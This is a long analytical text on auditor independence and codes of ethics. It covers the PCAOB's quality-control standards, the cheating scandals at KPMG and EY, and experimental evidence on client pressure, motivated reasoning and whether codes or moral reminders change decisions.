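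EI 1000 is due to take effect on December 15, 2026, a year later than planned. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of QC 1000* (2024) approved it together with QC 1000, a standard on firms' quality controls, and set December 2025 as the date for both. In August 2025 the PCAOB postponed the whole package and kept ET 102 in force until the new date. Lynn (2026), in *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard*, cites a Reuters report that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had pushed for the delay because of feedback from audit firms. The SEC approved changes to QC 1000 on November 2, 2026, without a second delay. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, still gave December 15 as the date for QC 1000, and the PCAOB's text of EI 1000 gives the same date.

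Those changes weakened one check on the firms. QC 1000 requires a firm to identify risks to the quality of its audits, respond to them, and report to the PCAOB each year on whether its controls work. In the 2024 version, firms with more than 100 listed clients also needed at least one outsider to evaluate the judgements behind that report. This would have applied to only 13 of about 1,600 registered firms, but those include the largest. The PCAOB (2026) removed the requirement in September, arguing that its amendments would reduce costs without compromising investor protection. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* describes the requirement as one of the two most contentious in the original standard. Without it, a firm's controls can again go without outside evaluation until the firm is inspected.

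### Leaked inspection lists and shared exam answers

Some of the largest penalties against audit firms have been for misconduct unrelated to a client's accounts. In June 2019, KPMG's US firm agreed to pay the SEC $50 million. KPMG had hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Senior staff then had people review and revise the files for some of those audits after the firm had issued its opinions. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training tests. Some had lowered the pass mark by altering the web links to the tests, and passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct.

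In June 2022, EY's US firm paid a $100 million penalty, the SEC's largest against an audit firm at the time. Between 2017 and 2021, 49 of its auditors sent or received answers to an ethics exam that accountants take to qualify, and hundreds of others cheated on courses they needed to keep their licences. Many of their colleagues knew about the cheating and didn't report it. EY also admitted that it had withheld evidence of the misconduct from the SEC's investigators.

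Similar cases followed in the Netherlands. In April 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million and permanently barred its former head of audit, after hundreds of the firm's staff had shared answers to training tests over about five years. In June 2025 it fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million for similar conduct.

The people who cheated on these tests had accepted a code that required honesty, and they broke it when the breach seemed harmless and colleagues were doing the same. This doesn't prove that they would give in to a client, since many may only have wanted to save time. The silence of those who knew about the cheating at EY is probably a more serious problem for codes, because a code is supposed to work partly through colleagues.

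Regulators could prove the breaches of integrity in these cases without judging what an asset was worth, because a test has correct answers, and emails and computer records show who shared them.

KPMG's use of the inspection lists raises a different problem, because it was a response to enforcement. The firm had done badly in earlier inspections and wanted better results, and revising the files was quicker than improving the audits.

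### Whether inspection improves audits

There is fairly good evidence that inspection changes what auditors do. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments did not allow it. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but Lamoreaux found no such gap before inspections began.

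In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox compared audit firms with one another and over time. When inspectors found more failings in a firm's audits of clients' financial controls, the firm later gave more adverse opinions on those controls. The firms also gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained misstatements. These clients probably deserved them, so caution alone may not explain the increase. Audit fees rose too, which suggests that the firms were doing more work.

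*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once their auditors came under PCAOB oversight. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, but they could be wrong, so this is evidence only about independence in appearance.

None of these studies can distinguish an auditor who has become more honest from one who expects an inspector to read the file. The difference may not matter much to investors as long as inspections continue. According to Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, Logothetis plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' systems of quality control. This might identify the causes of bad audits earlier. But DeFond and Lennox measured how firms responded to failings in particular audits, so their results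 may not apply to the new approach.

Disciplinary records are much weaker evidence than these studies because they omit undetected breaches. If regulators punish ten auditors in a year for yielding to clients, those ten could be half of those who did or 1% of them. If the number falls to five the next year, auditors may have behaved better, or a regulator with a smaller budget may have inspected fewer audits. The records also overrepresent breaches that are easy to prove, such as sharing exam answers. If a partner persuades himself that £38 million is the right figure, his file will look like ordinary professional judgement, and an inspector may well agree with him.

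## Models and experiments on judgement under client pressure

Economic models of auditing mostly describe partners who knowingly weigh a client's fees against the risk of punishment, while many psychologists think that partners more often deceive themselves. A partner who accepts a retailer's valuation of £38 million for coats that his team expects to sell for £31 million may have decided that the fees are worth the risk. Or he may believe the figure, because he wanted the dispute to end and found some reasons to expect good spring sales. The difference matters for codes of ethics because a penalty can't easily deter people from something they don't know they are doing.

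### What an auditor loses with a client

The best-known economic model comes from DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) and a companion paper of the same year. Simunic and Stein set out the model's steps and then criticise them in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986).

A new client costs more to audit in the first year because the staff have to learn how the business works. Competing firms will bid less than that first audit will cost them, since the winner expects to make up the loss later. Suppose the retailer pays £1.2 million a year for its audit, which costs the firm £1.8 million in the first year and £800,000 a year after that. The firm loses £600,000 in the first year and then makes £400,000 a year. If the retailer left after the second year, the firm would have lost £200,000 overall. The retailer's power over the firm comes from these future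 profits, not from the size of the fee. If each year's fee just covered that year's costs, the firm would lose nothing when the retailer left.

DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to resist pressure from any one of them. If people discover that a firm helped one client mislead investors, its opinions become less valuable to all the others, and some may leave. The profits from those clients act as a bond that the firm forfeits if it is caught cheating. A large firm has more to lose, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent. The retailer is a tiny client for its audit firm, so the firm would be foolish to risk losing the others for it, though a partner whose bonus depends on the retailer might think the risk worthwhile.

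DeAngelo also defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions. If the retailer's auditors have an 80% chance of discovering that the coats are overvalued, and a 50% chance of reporting it if they do, the quality of the audit on this point is 40%. Better training might raise the chance of discovery to 90%, which would increase the total to only 45%, whereas raising the chance of reporting to 90% would increase it to 72%.

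Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much as they get to know a client. They also found the link between a firm's other clients and its chance of discovering a breach "very vague". The first objection weakens the argument only to a limited extent, because an auditor has something to lose with any client that will be profitable in future, whatever the source of the profit. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) used audit records and found that auditors reported more conservatively on larger clients, which gives some support to the idea of a bond.

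### A rule for when an auditor would give in

A simple rule, which is only an illustration, can combine these pressures with a sense of duty. The auditor gives in when:

value of the client × added chance of keeping it > (chance of detection × loss if detected) + personal cost of breaking a duty

The retailer is worth £2 million to the firm if it stays for another five years at £400,000 a year, ignoring interest. If giving in over the coats raises the chance of keeping it from 40% to 90%, the firm gains £1 million on average, before counting the risk of detection. If there is a 5% chance of detection, and detection would cost £10 million in fines, lawsuits and lost clients, the expected loss is £500,000. The firm would still gain £500,000 on average by giving in, so only a sense of duty would lead it to refuse.

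A duty-based code tries to close the gap directly, while an instrumental code can close it by changing the other four terms, if firms follow its rules.

| Term | Change that would close the gap | What might bring it about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the client | From £2 million to £1 million | Limits on fees and other services |
| Added chance of keeping the client | From 0.5 to 0.25 | Other firms that would also refuse the £40 million figure |
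| Chance of detection | From 5% to 10% | Outside reviewers and more inspections |
| Loss if detected | From £10 million to £20 million | Larger fines, or the loss of a licence |
| Personal cost of breaking a duty | From nothing to £500,000 | Training and a strong belief in the duty |

Smaller changes would also close the gap if combined, such as cutting the client's value to £1.5 million and raising the chance of detection to 7.5%.

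The partner's financial incentives may differ from the firm's. If he receives a tenth of the retailer's profits as a bonus, he gains only £100,000 on average by giving in. If detection would cost him a career worth £3 million, a 5% chance of detection costs him £150,000 on average, and he should refuse even if he has no sense of duty. How a firm pays its partners therefore affects how much it has to rely on their sense of duty.

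The rule treats duty as a price, but someone with a strict sense of duty would not refuse to sign a false opinion at £400,000 and agree at £600,000. Some people do have a price, though, and for them a duty that is strong enough for one client may be too weak for another. With a client worth £20 million and the other numbers unchanged, the gap would be £9.5 million.

### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

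All of this assumes the auditor knows the figure is wrong. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far their conflicts of interest have compromised them, so most bad audits don't begin with a decision to cheat.

The mechanism is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, often without noticing, to support the conclusion one has an interest in. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be rational and look for reasons that would convince a neutral observer, which limits what they can believe. The partner couldn't persuade himself that the coats were worth £100 million, but he could persuade himself that they were worth £38 million if he thought about last year's cold spring and forgot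 about the year before.

If the auditor does persuade himself that he is doing nothing wrong, much of the decision rule no longer applies. He doesn't expect to be caught, and his conscience is clear. DeAngelo's definition also becomes hard to apply, because the auditor hasn't reported the problem but hasn't fully discovered it either. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes the American institute's ban on knowingly misrepresenting facts, but he won't feel that he is breaking it.

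### Whose side the auditor is on

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this account on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, who had an average of five years' experience. Each read five hypothetical cases that accounting standards didn't clearly settle. In one, a chain of sports shops had sold lifetime memberships and counted all the money as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

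The auditors working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, and those working for the investor in 21%. Nine people withdrew their answers, but the difference among the rest was statistically significant (p = 0.037). The auditors also gave their own view of the correct figures. Those working for the company gave slightly more favourable figures, but the paper reports this difference as not significant (p = 0.081). The F statistic printed next to it, 4.07, would normally give a p-value of about 0.046, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.

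A gap of eight percentage points is small, but a few words in a questionnaire produced it. Nobody offered these auditors a fee or asked them to face a client. They also had unusual reasons to be careful, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". The experiment had no neutral group, so the auditors working for the investor may have been unusually strict, rather than the company's auditors unusually lenient. Even so, both groups answered the same question, whether the accounts complied with the standards, and the answer shouldn't depend on whom the auditor works for.

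To test whether money or personal ties cause this kind of bias, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with members of the public. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers first advised their clients openly. Then each gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. An adviser earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors.

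Everyone had read the same information about the company. The sellers' advisers privately estimated its value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Most had some idea that their role had affected them, but they greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

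The researchers paid some advisers a fixed fee, gave others a share of the client's gains, and let a third group hope that the client would reward them with more business. The method of payment had no detectable effect on the private estimates. But there were only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, so the study could have missed quite a large effect and is weak evidence that money doesn't matter.

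Payment did affect the open advice. Advisers hoping for more business endorsed the client's valuation without changes only 17% of the time, while the others did so about half the time. But two-thirds of the changes made by advisers hoping for more business pushed the valuation further in the client's favour. Somebody judging auditors by how often they disagree with clients could therefore mistake such changes for independence.

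In the last experiment, another 112 people played the same roles for a fixed fee. Some advisers never met their clients, others sat beside them, and others chatted with them for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and closeness to the client made no significant difference. When offered a bet on their accuracy, 57% of the advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were that close.

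These advisers had to take a side before they tried to be neutral, and an auditor is not supposed to take sides. Moore and colleagues accept that the advisers may simply have wanted to be consistent with what they had already said in public. But some auditors are in a similar position. A firm that has argued in a tax dispute that the retailer values its stock correctly may find it hard to abandon that public position during the audit. A $3 bonus is also a weak incentive to think hard, and an auditor with a licence at stake might try harder.

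Moore and colleagues criticise codes for usually responding to a conflict of interest by telling professionals not to be influenced by it, and they suggest that the only cure may be to remove the conflict. This criticism is fair when a code simply requires objectivity, but less fair to the international code's safeguards, such as outside review. These can work even if the partner never notices the bias, though they leave the main conflict in place.

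### Reading the same words in opposite ways

Vague standards make motivated reasoning easier. In *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) asked experienced auditors whether they would let a client use an aggressive accounting method, one that makes the client's results look better. The answer depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated".

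The researchers designed the experiment so that deciding the amount could be reasonably estimated would justify the aggressive method for some auditors and the conservative one for others. To give an invented example, one rule might let a company record a sale if it can reasonably estimate how many goods customers will return, while another might require it to record a loss if it can reasonably estimate the damage. The researchers also varied how risky the client was for the auditor, for example by making a lawsuit more likely.

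Hackenbrack and Nelson found that auditors facing moderate risk allowed the aggressive method, while those facing high risk insisted on the conservative one. Both groups interpreted the standard in a way that supported their decision, so what they took "reasonably estimated" to mean depended partly on which answer suited them.

This result partly supports both accounts. The auditors became stricter when they had more to lose, as the decision rule predicts, but they presented this as an interpretation of the standard and may well have believed it. This suggests that penalties can affect even an auditor who isn't consciously calculating, although Moore and colleagues are probably right that punishment seems remote compared with an angry client. Fear of lawsuits can make an auditor want to believe the cautious answer, just as hope of future fees can make them want to believe the lenient one.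 An auditor biased towards caution isn't objective either, and could force a healthy company to report a loss it hasn't made.

### Threats and bonuses

An experiment published in 2025 closely resembles the dispute over the coats. In *The effects of performance-based profit-sharing schemes and client pressure*, Das, Chong and colleagues asked 95 American auditors, most of them senior, to imagine being the partner in charge of an electronics company's audit. The company had set aside $2 million to cover the falling value of obsolete stock, but the audit team thought it needed $7 million. The company was also discussing a merger, and setting aside the extra $5 million could disrupt it.

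Some auditors read that the company's finance chief had threatened to replace their firm and hinted at higher fees if the merger succeeded. Others read only that they had this impression themselves. Half were told that their bonus depended on their local office's profits, and the other half that it depended on the whole firm's profits. The researchers then asked the auditors for the lowest allowance they would accept without qualifying their opinion.

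| Bonus depends on | Client pressure | Lowest allowance accepted (average) | Share of the $5 million conceded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local office | Open threat | $4.39 million | 52% |
| Local office | Impression only | $5.02 million | 40% |
| Whole firm | Open threat | $5.05 million | 39% |
| Whole firm | Impression only | $5.30 million | 34% |

Even the group under the mildest pressure gave up about a third of the adjustment, although nearly all participants agreed to some extent that accounting standards required them to reduce the company's profit. If the retailer's partner behaved like the auditors in the study, he would accept between £34.1 million and £35.7 million for the coats. The study doesn't show that pressure caused the whole concession, because no group was free of pressure and auditors may routinely compromise with clients on uncertain estimates.

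The evidence for differences between the groups is weaker than it looks. Das and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant effect in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the effect of the open threat would narrowly miss significance. They also expected an office-based bonus to make a threat more effective, but the direct test found no significant interaction. They report support from a contrast designed to fit their prediction, but such a contrast can be significant even if bonuses and threats have separate effects.

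Another problem with the finding about bonuses is that both groups gave the same average answer, 3.38 out of 4, when asked how far their bonus depended on this client. They may not have taken the imaginary bonus seriously, in which case it's hard to say why it changed their decisions. But the finding fits earlier research, which Das and colleagues cite, linking larger profit pools to better audits. It also fits the decision rule, because sharing profits across the whole firm makes each client less valuable to its own partner.

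Clients may influence auditors' judgement without making a threat. In *The effect of performance feedback and client importance*, 71 auditors made less ethical judgements on a matter of public consequence when the client was more important. Negative feedback on their performance also made their judgements less ethical, but on a task whose consequences concerned the auditor. In another experiment, *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors’ Willingness to Challenge*, auditors who had served a client well were less willing to challenge its accounting if they saw good service as a sign of their commitment. The effect disappeared when good service was described as progress towards a goal. A firm that praises its staff for commitment to clients could unintentionally weaken their objectivity.

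Strong pressure can also lead auditors to resist the client. Das and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Hatfield and others in which auditors under high pressure proposed smaller adjustments. But *Auditors Dilemma*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that auditors who felt that the pressure was too intense and threatened their self-image as independent professionals proposed larger adjustments than those who felt less pressure. An aggressive finance director may remind the audit partner of a duty he would have forgotten with a friendlier one. A duty-based code could therefore matter partly because it helps form the self-image that the auditor is defending.

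### When disclosure and good conduct make things worse

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore concluded from a 2005 experiment that disclosing a conflict of interest can make the problem worse, even though disclosure lets outsiders decide how much to trust an auditor. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes the experiment, in which advisers estimated the value of the coins in a jar and passed their estimates to other people, who earned more for guessing the value accurately. Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the guess was higher. These advisers inflated their estimates, and the people they advised guessed far too high. The advisers' estimates were no less inflated when the experimenters disclosed the conflict.

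Suppose, for example, that the jar holds £10 and the adviser says £14. A listener who knows about the conflict takes off £2 and guesses £12, which is closer than £14. But if the adviser feels that the listener has had fair warning and says £17, the same discount gives a guess of £15, which is further off than £14. Disclosure helps only if listeners discount the advice by more than the adviser raises it in response, and they rarely know how much that is. Investors have the same difficulty when they read how much an audit client paid for tax advice. Unlike the advisers, an auditor has to defend a figure against written standards and evidence in a file, so the results may not fully apply to auditors.

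Good conduct can apparently have a similar effect. Bucaro and Estep (2022) found that auditors accepted more aggressive reporting from a client after reporting a serious weakness in its financial controls than after reporting none. The researchers attribute this to psychological licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel freer to behave less well afterwards. In a second experiment, prompting auditors to think about audit quality reduced the effect. An auditor who has been strict about the retailer's stock records may therefore feel entitled to be lenient about the coats. For the same reason, studies of inspection that count the weaknesses auditors report could make the auditors' work as a whole look stricter than it is.

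### Studies that found little effect, and the missing colleagues

Not every study finds that auditors give in to client pressure. *Independence of Audit Ethical Decision Making Process* (Putri, Adawiyah and Pramuka, 2017) analysed answers from 47 auditors in Central Java and Yogyakarta to hypothetical cases sent by post. The auditors' decisions did not change significantly when the client could dismiss them. However, the cases with the most pressure combined threats of dismissal and litigation. These could have cancelled each other out, because an auditor might give in to avoid dismissal but stand firm to avoid a lawsuit. Each participant also saw several versions of the case, and anyone who guessed the study's purpose would have known which answers looked good.

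*Governance Factors Affecting Internal Auditors' Ethical Decision Making* (O'Leary and Stewart, 2007) surveyed 66 internal auditors, who are employees of the organisations they check. Pressure from management had no significant effect on their answers. The researchers handed out about 250 questionnaires at a professional conference, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in ethics. The respondents were also predicting what another auditor would do, not what they would do themselves. O'Leary and Stewart suggest that the difference between the strong and weak versions of their cases may have been too small to affect the answers.

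These studies are too small to show that client pressure has no effect, but they are a reason not to assume that it always has one. Even in the experiments that found an effect, it was often modest, and many auditors resisted the pressure.

Experiments also leave out most of what auditors have at stake. Participants typically read a short case and lose nothing, whatever they decide. In a real audit, the partner could lose a client worth millions or be barred from the profession, and an experiment with imaginary bonuses can't show which prospect would influence the partner more. Some scholars think the threat of lawsuits is enough to balance the wish to please clients. Moore and colleagues reply that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two balanced exactly. They are right, but the remaining bias could be small, or could even make auditors too cautious.

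An experiment on auditors working alone also leaves out the influence of colleagues. A partner who wants to accept the £38 million valuation of the coats normally has to explain it to a manager who has seen the stock and to a reviewer who hasn't socialised with the finance director. Either of them might ask the question he has avoided. They might also share his interest in keeping the client, and their agreement would make it easier for him to believe the figure. The experiment can't show which is more likely, so a code that is supposed to work through colleagues could look weaker or stronger in it than in an audit firm.

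## Experiments on whether a code changes the decision

The experiments on client pressure can't show what a code of ethics does, because they didn't compare people who had a code with people who had none. Other researchers have tried to make that comparison by giving two groups the same decision and showing a code to only one of them, with mixed results. The results for qualified accountants are also hard to interpret, because the accountants who aren't shown the code already know it. With accountants, these experiments test the effect of a reminder, not what would happen if the profession had never written a code.

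### A code and a stock write-down

Pflugrath, Martinov-Bennie and Chen (2007), in *The impact of codes of ethics and experience on auditor judgments*, asked 112 professional accountants and auditing students to make judgements about writing down a company's stock, in a case much like the dispute over the clothing retailer's coats. Some participants had an organisation's code of conduct in front of them and others did not. The accountants made better judgements with the code, but the students did not.

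The researchers concluded that a code improves judgement when the reader has enough general experience. This is plausible, because a student who reads a code and tries to be objective about the coats may not know to check what similar coats sold for last spring. An experienced accountant knows what to check and may only need a reason to do it.

Another possible explanation is that the accountants had worked for employers and most of the students had not. The code belonged to an organisation, not to the profession, so the accountants may have been responding to the knowledge that an employer can punish staff for ignoring its code. The experiment can't separate the effect of auditing experience from the effect of having been employed.

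The experiment was also small. Its four groups (accountants and students, each with and without the code) averaged about 28 people, so chance could account for some of the difference between the accountants and the students.

### Integrity and advocacy in tax work

The American code requires integrity of all accountants, but it also recognises that a tax accountant may act as an advocate for the client. In this respect, tax accountants have a harder code to follow than auditors. Fatemi, Hasseldine and Hite (2018), in *The Influence of Ethical Codes of Conduct on Professionalism in Tax Practice*, tested what happens when accountants read one or both of these standards just before they advise a client. They recruited 132 accountants who worked mainly in tax, about half of them partners or the equivalent, and analysed the answers of the 129 who correctly remembered what they had read.

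The client in the case was the chief executive of a company that had used the accountant's firm for many years. He had bought land, divided it into 110 building lots, put in roads and drains, and sold the lots at a gain of $500,000. He would pay tax on the gain at 20% if he counted as an investor, but at about 40% if he counted as a dealer in land, a difference of about $100,000. Which he was had a fairly clear answer, unlike the value of the coats. Four tax specialists consulted by other researchers put the chance that a court would accept him as an investor at only 14% on average.

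The accountants rated their recommendation from −3 (strongly recommend reporting as a dealer) to +3 (strongly recommend reporting as an investor) and estimated his chance in court.

| What the accountants read before the case | Average recommendation | Estimated chance that a court would call him an investor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the code | −1.76 | 36% |
| Integrity only | −1.19 | 38% |
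| Advocacy only | −0.96 | 39% |
| Integrity, then advocacy | −1.60 | 26% |
| Advocacy, then integrity | −0.29 | 49% |

The accountants who read only about integrity did not differ significantly from those who read only about advocacy. But among those who read both, the order mattered a lot. Those who read about advocacy first were close to neutral on a case the specialists had found easy, and thought the client had an even chance in court.

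Fatemi and colleagues conclude that even a brief reminder of a professional standard can change accountants' judgements. Their data support this, but the clearest change was in the client's favour, among accountants who had just read that they might act as the client's advocate. The group that read nothing from the code gave the most cautious recommendations, and the accountants who read about integrity first did not differ significantly from them. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that reading about integrity made accountants more careful.

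One reason may be that these accountants already had the standard in mind. In an earlier interview study cited by Fatemi and colleagues, tax practitioners described professional standards as "in the back of our mind all the time", though they rarely read them. If so, they would learn nothing new from a paragraph on integrity, but a paragraph on advocacy might remind them of a permission they had not been thinking about. Fatemi and colleagues also expect that the standards would have had larger effects in a more ambiguous case, but they did not test one.

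Only 14% of the accountants said the integrity standard required them to be less favourable to the client, while 28% said it required them to be more favourable and 58% chose the neutral answer. The text they had read forbids deceit but allows for "the honest difference of opinion", which could reassure an accountant who wants to help a client. The groups did not differ in how they said they interpreted the standards, even though their recommendations differed, so the accountants may not have noticed the influence of what they had read.

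These findings come from groups of about 25 people and a single case, but the researchers predicted the effect of order in advance, which makes it less likely to be a fluke. They recommend that when a profession presents two standards that conflict, it put the more important one first. That seems sensible, but the need for it is slightly worrying. If the order of two paragraphs can change advice worth $100,000 to a client, an employer who wanted favourable advice could choose the order that encourages it.

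### Principles for some people and rules for others

Experiments can also help in choosing between broad principles and specific rules. Many people have argued that rules encourage accountants to look for loopholes and that principles would make them behave better. Herron and Gilbertson (2004), in *Ethical principles vs. ethical rules*, pointed out that nobody had tested this. The American code contained both, so they could give participants either its principles or its rules and ask them whether to accept a questionable audit client.

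They also measured how participants reasoned about moral questions. Some people mostly ask what the rules require, and others reason from general principles. Participants were more likely to see a threat to their independence, and to turn the client down, when the form of the code (rules or principles) matched the way they reasoned.

If this is right, replacing rules with principles would help some accountants and leave others with less guidance. A code that combines both, like IESBA's, would give each group the form that suits it, but it might not work as well as that form alone. An accountant who has both might rely on whichever is more convenient, just as the auditors in Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment chose the convenient reading of "reasonably estimated".

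It is still unclear from later work how much the form of a code matters. When other researchers taught codes to accounting students, the students' judgements about ethical problems improved, but whether the codes used principles or rules made no significant difference to how well the students noticed problems of independence. In another experiment, people's answers to an ethical dilemma depended on which of four differently worded provisions on integrity and objectivity they had consulted. It is also easier to turn away a doubtful new client, as in Herron and Gilbertson's experiment, than to resist pressure from one that already pays the firm £1.2 million a year.

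### Software developers and the ACM code

Software development is closer to the work of AI evaluators than accounting is, and the results there are more discouraging. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision making. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested that claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

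Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others read that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 situations, which the researchers had drawn mainly from developers' questions on an online forum and from an earlier study of business students. For each situation, participants could choose between two actions or say they were unsure.

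The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One situation resembled a lawsuit between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber over software code that an engineer had taken home. Developers could copy company data to a personal drive and work from home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late both in the group that had seen the code of ethics (41 of 49) and in the group that had not (47 of 56).

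Another situation was based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an official test. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) of those who had not. The difference is too small to suggest that the code did any harm, but 43% is a remarkably high share for people who had just read a code of ethics. Their answers to the questionnaire had no consequences for them, and some might have refused in practice.

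The study has two weaknesses that make "no effect" too strong a conclusion. First, it was small, as the researchers acknowledge. If about 40% of developers would choose a particular answer without the code, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting the code's effect only if the code changed that figure by at least about 27 percentage points. Many useful effects would be smaller. Second, the comparison group had just read that the company had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore compared a detailed code with a general statement about ethics, which may have been enough to make people think about right and wrong.

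It is less likely that participants ignored the code. The researchers tracked whether students opened the full text or spent at least thirty seconds on the company's description, and excluding the two students who did neither left the result unchanged. They did not track this for the professionals.

The students' answers did differ according to whether they mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked afterwards if they recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned it had agreed to write the software, and the other 44 were more likely to have agreed (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might learn more from seeing how their decisions resemble well-known scandals than from reading a code. But the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may be more careful in other ways.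 Some may also have recognised the case while answering and realised which answer the researchers wanted.

Earlier experiments in other occupations had been more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect. One of the two, by Arthur Brief and others in 1996, was about fraudulent financial reporting, which is closer to an auditor's work than most. This count is weak evidence, because journals have often preferred positive results and small studies that find no effect can easily go unpublished.

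### The Ten Commandments and 25 laboratories

For about ten years, the best-known evidence that moral reminders work came from an experiment that Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published in 2008. They asked people to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, and then to solve number puzzles called matrices. Some participants could cheat by claiming more correct answers than they had. According to Collins in *Does a moral reminder decrease cheating?*, these participants took their answer sheets with them, and two students picked at random received $10 for each puzzle they claimed to have solved.

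Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average, according to the summary in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. Mazar and colleagues argued that people cheat only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that a reminder of a moral standard makes it harder to cheat and keep that self-image. The theory appeals to people who write codes of ethics because it implies that a reminder just before a decision could reduce misconduct without inspectors or fines.

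The finding was not replicated in a much larger test. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) organised 25 preregistered repetitions of the experiment with 5,786 people. Their main analysis used 19 of these, with 4,674 people. Participants who could cheat claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles after recalling the commandments than after recalling the books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which is consistent with no effect or a tiny one in either direction, but not with an effect close to the original 1.45.

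This is much stronger evidence than any of the small studies of codes, and it should lower confidence in brief reminders generally. It bears less directly on professional codes, because the participants had not joined a profession whose members had agreed to keep the Ten Commandments, and they had no colleagues who would be let down if they broke them. Michael Davis describes a code as an agreement that members rely on each other to keep, and on that account a list that people recall alone before a puzzle should have little effect. The commandments also contain nothing about number puzzles, whereas a code for auditors can refer to the decision they face. Still, a firm that asks its staff to reread the code each year can no longer cite the 2008 result as a reason to expect better audits afterwards.

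### A licensing exam with less ethics in it

The most encouraging evidence comes from data on real misconduct rather than questionnaires. Many American investment advisers have to pass the Series 66 exam, which has one section on rules and ethics and another on technical subjects such as capital markets. Rules and ethics made up 80% of the exam until the end of 2009, and their share fell to 50% in 2010. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used this change in *Can ethics be taught?* to compare advisers who had studied more ethics with those who had studied less.

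MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019) describes data on nearly 1.2 million investment advisers and other financial representatives between 2007 and 2017. Among advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, those who had passed the older exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the newer one.

Advisers who studied more of the rules may simply have known more about which acts were forbidden. To check this, the researchers looked separately at fraud, theft and deception, which people know are wrong without studying for an exam, and found a similar difference. They concluded that the exam had changed what advisers considered acceptable, not just what they knew. That is a reasonable inference, though studying the rules could also have made advisers more aware of the penalties for fraud.

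The exam made the most difference to the least experienced advisers. It made little or none to those who had spent several years in the industry or had already committed misconduct, and it made less difference in firms where misconduct was common. These limits matter for audit firms because a new auditor who arrives with high standards may lose them in an office where everyone shares answers to training tests, as staff at several large firms did.

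Walsh's *Can ethics be taught?* reports that advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave the bank Wells Fargo after its scandal over fraudulent accounts became public, and 6.5% more likely to leave firms before a major scandal. Leaving protects an adviser's own reputation but not necessarily the firm's customers, who lose one of the people most likely to object.

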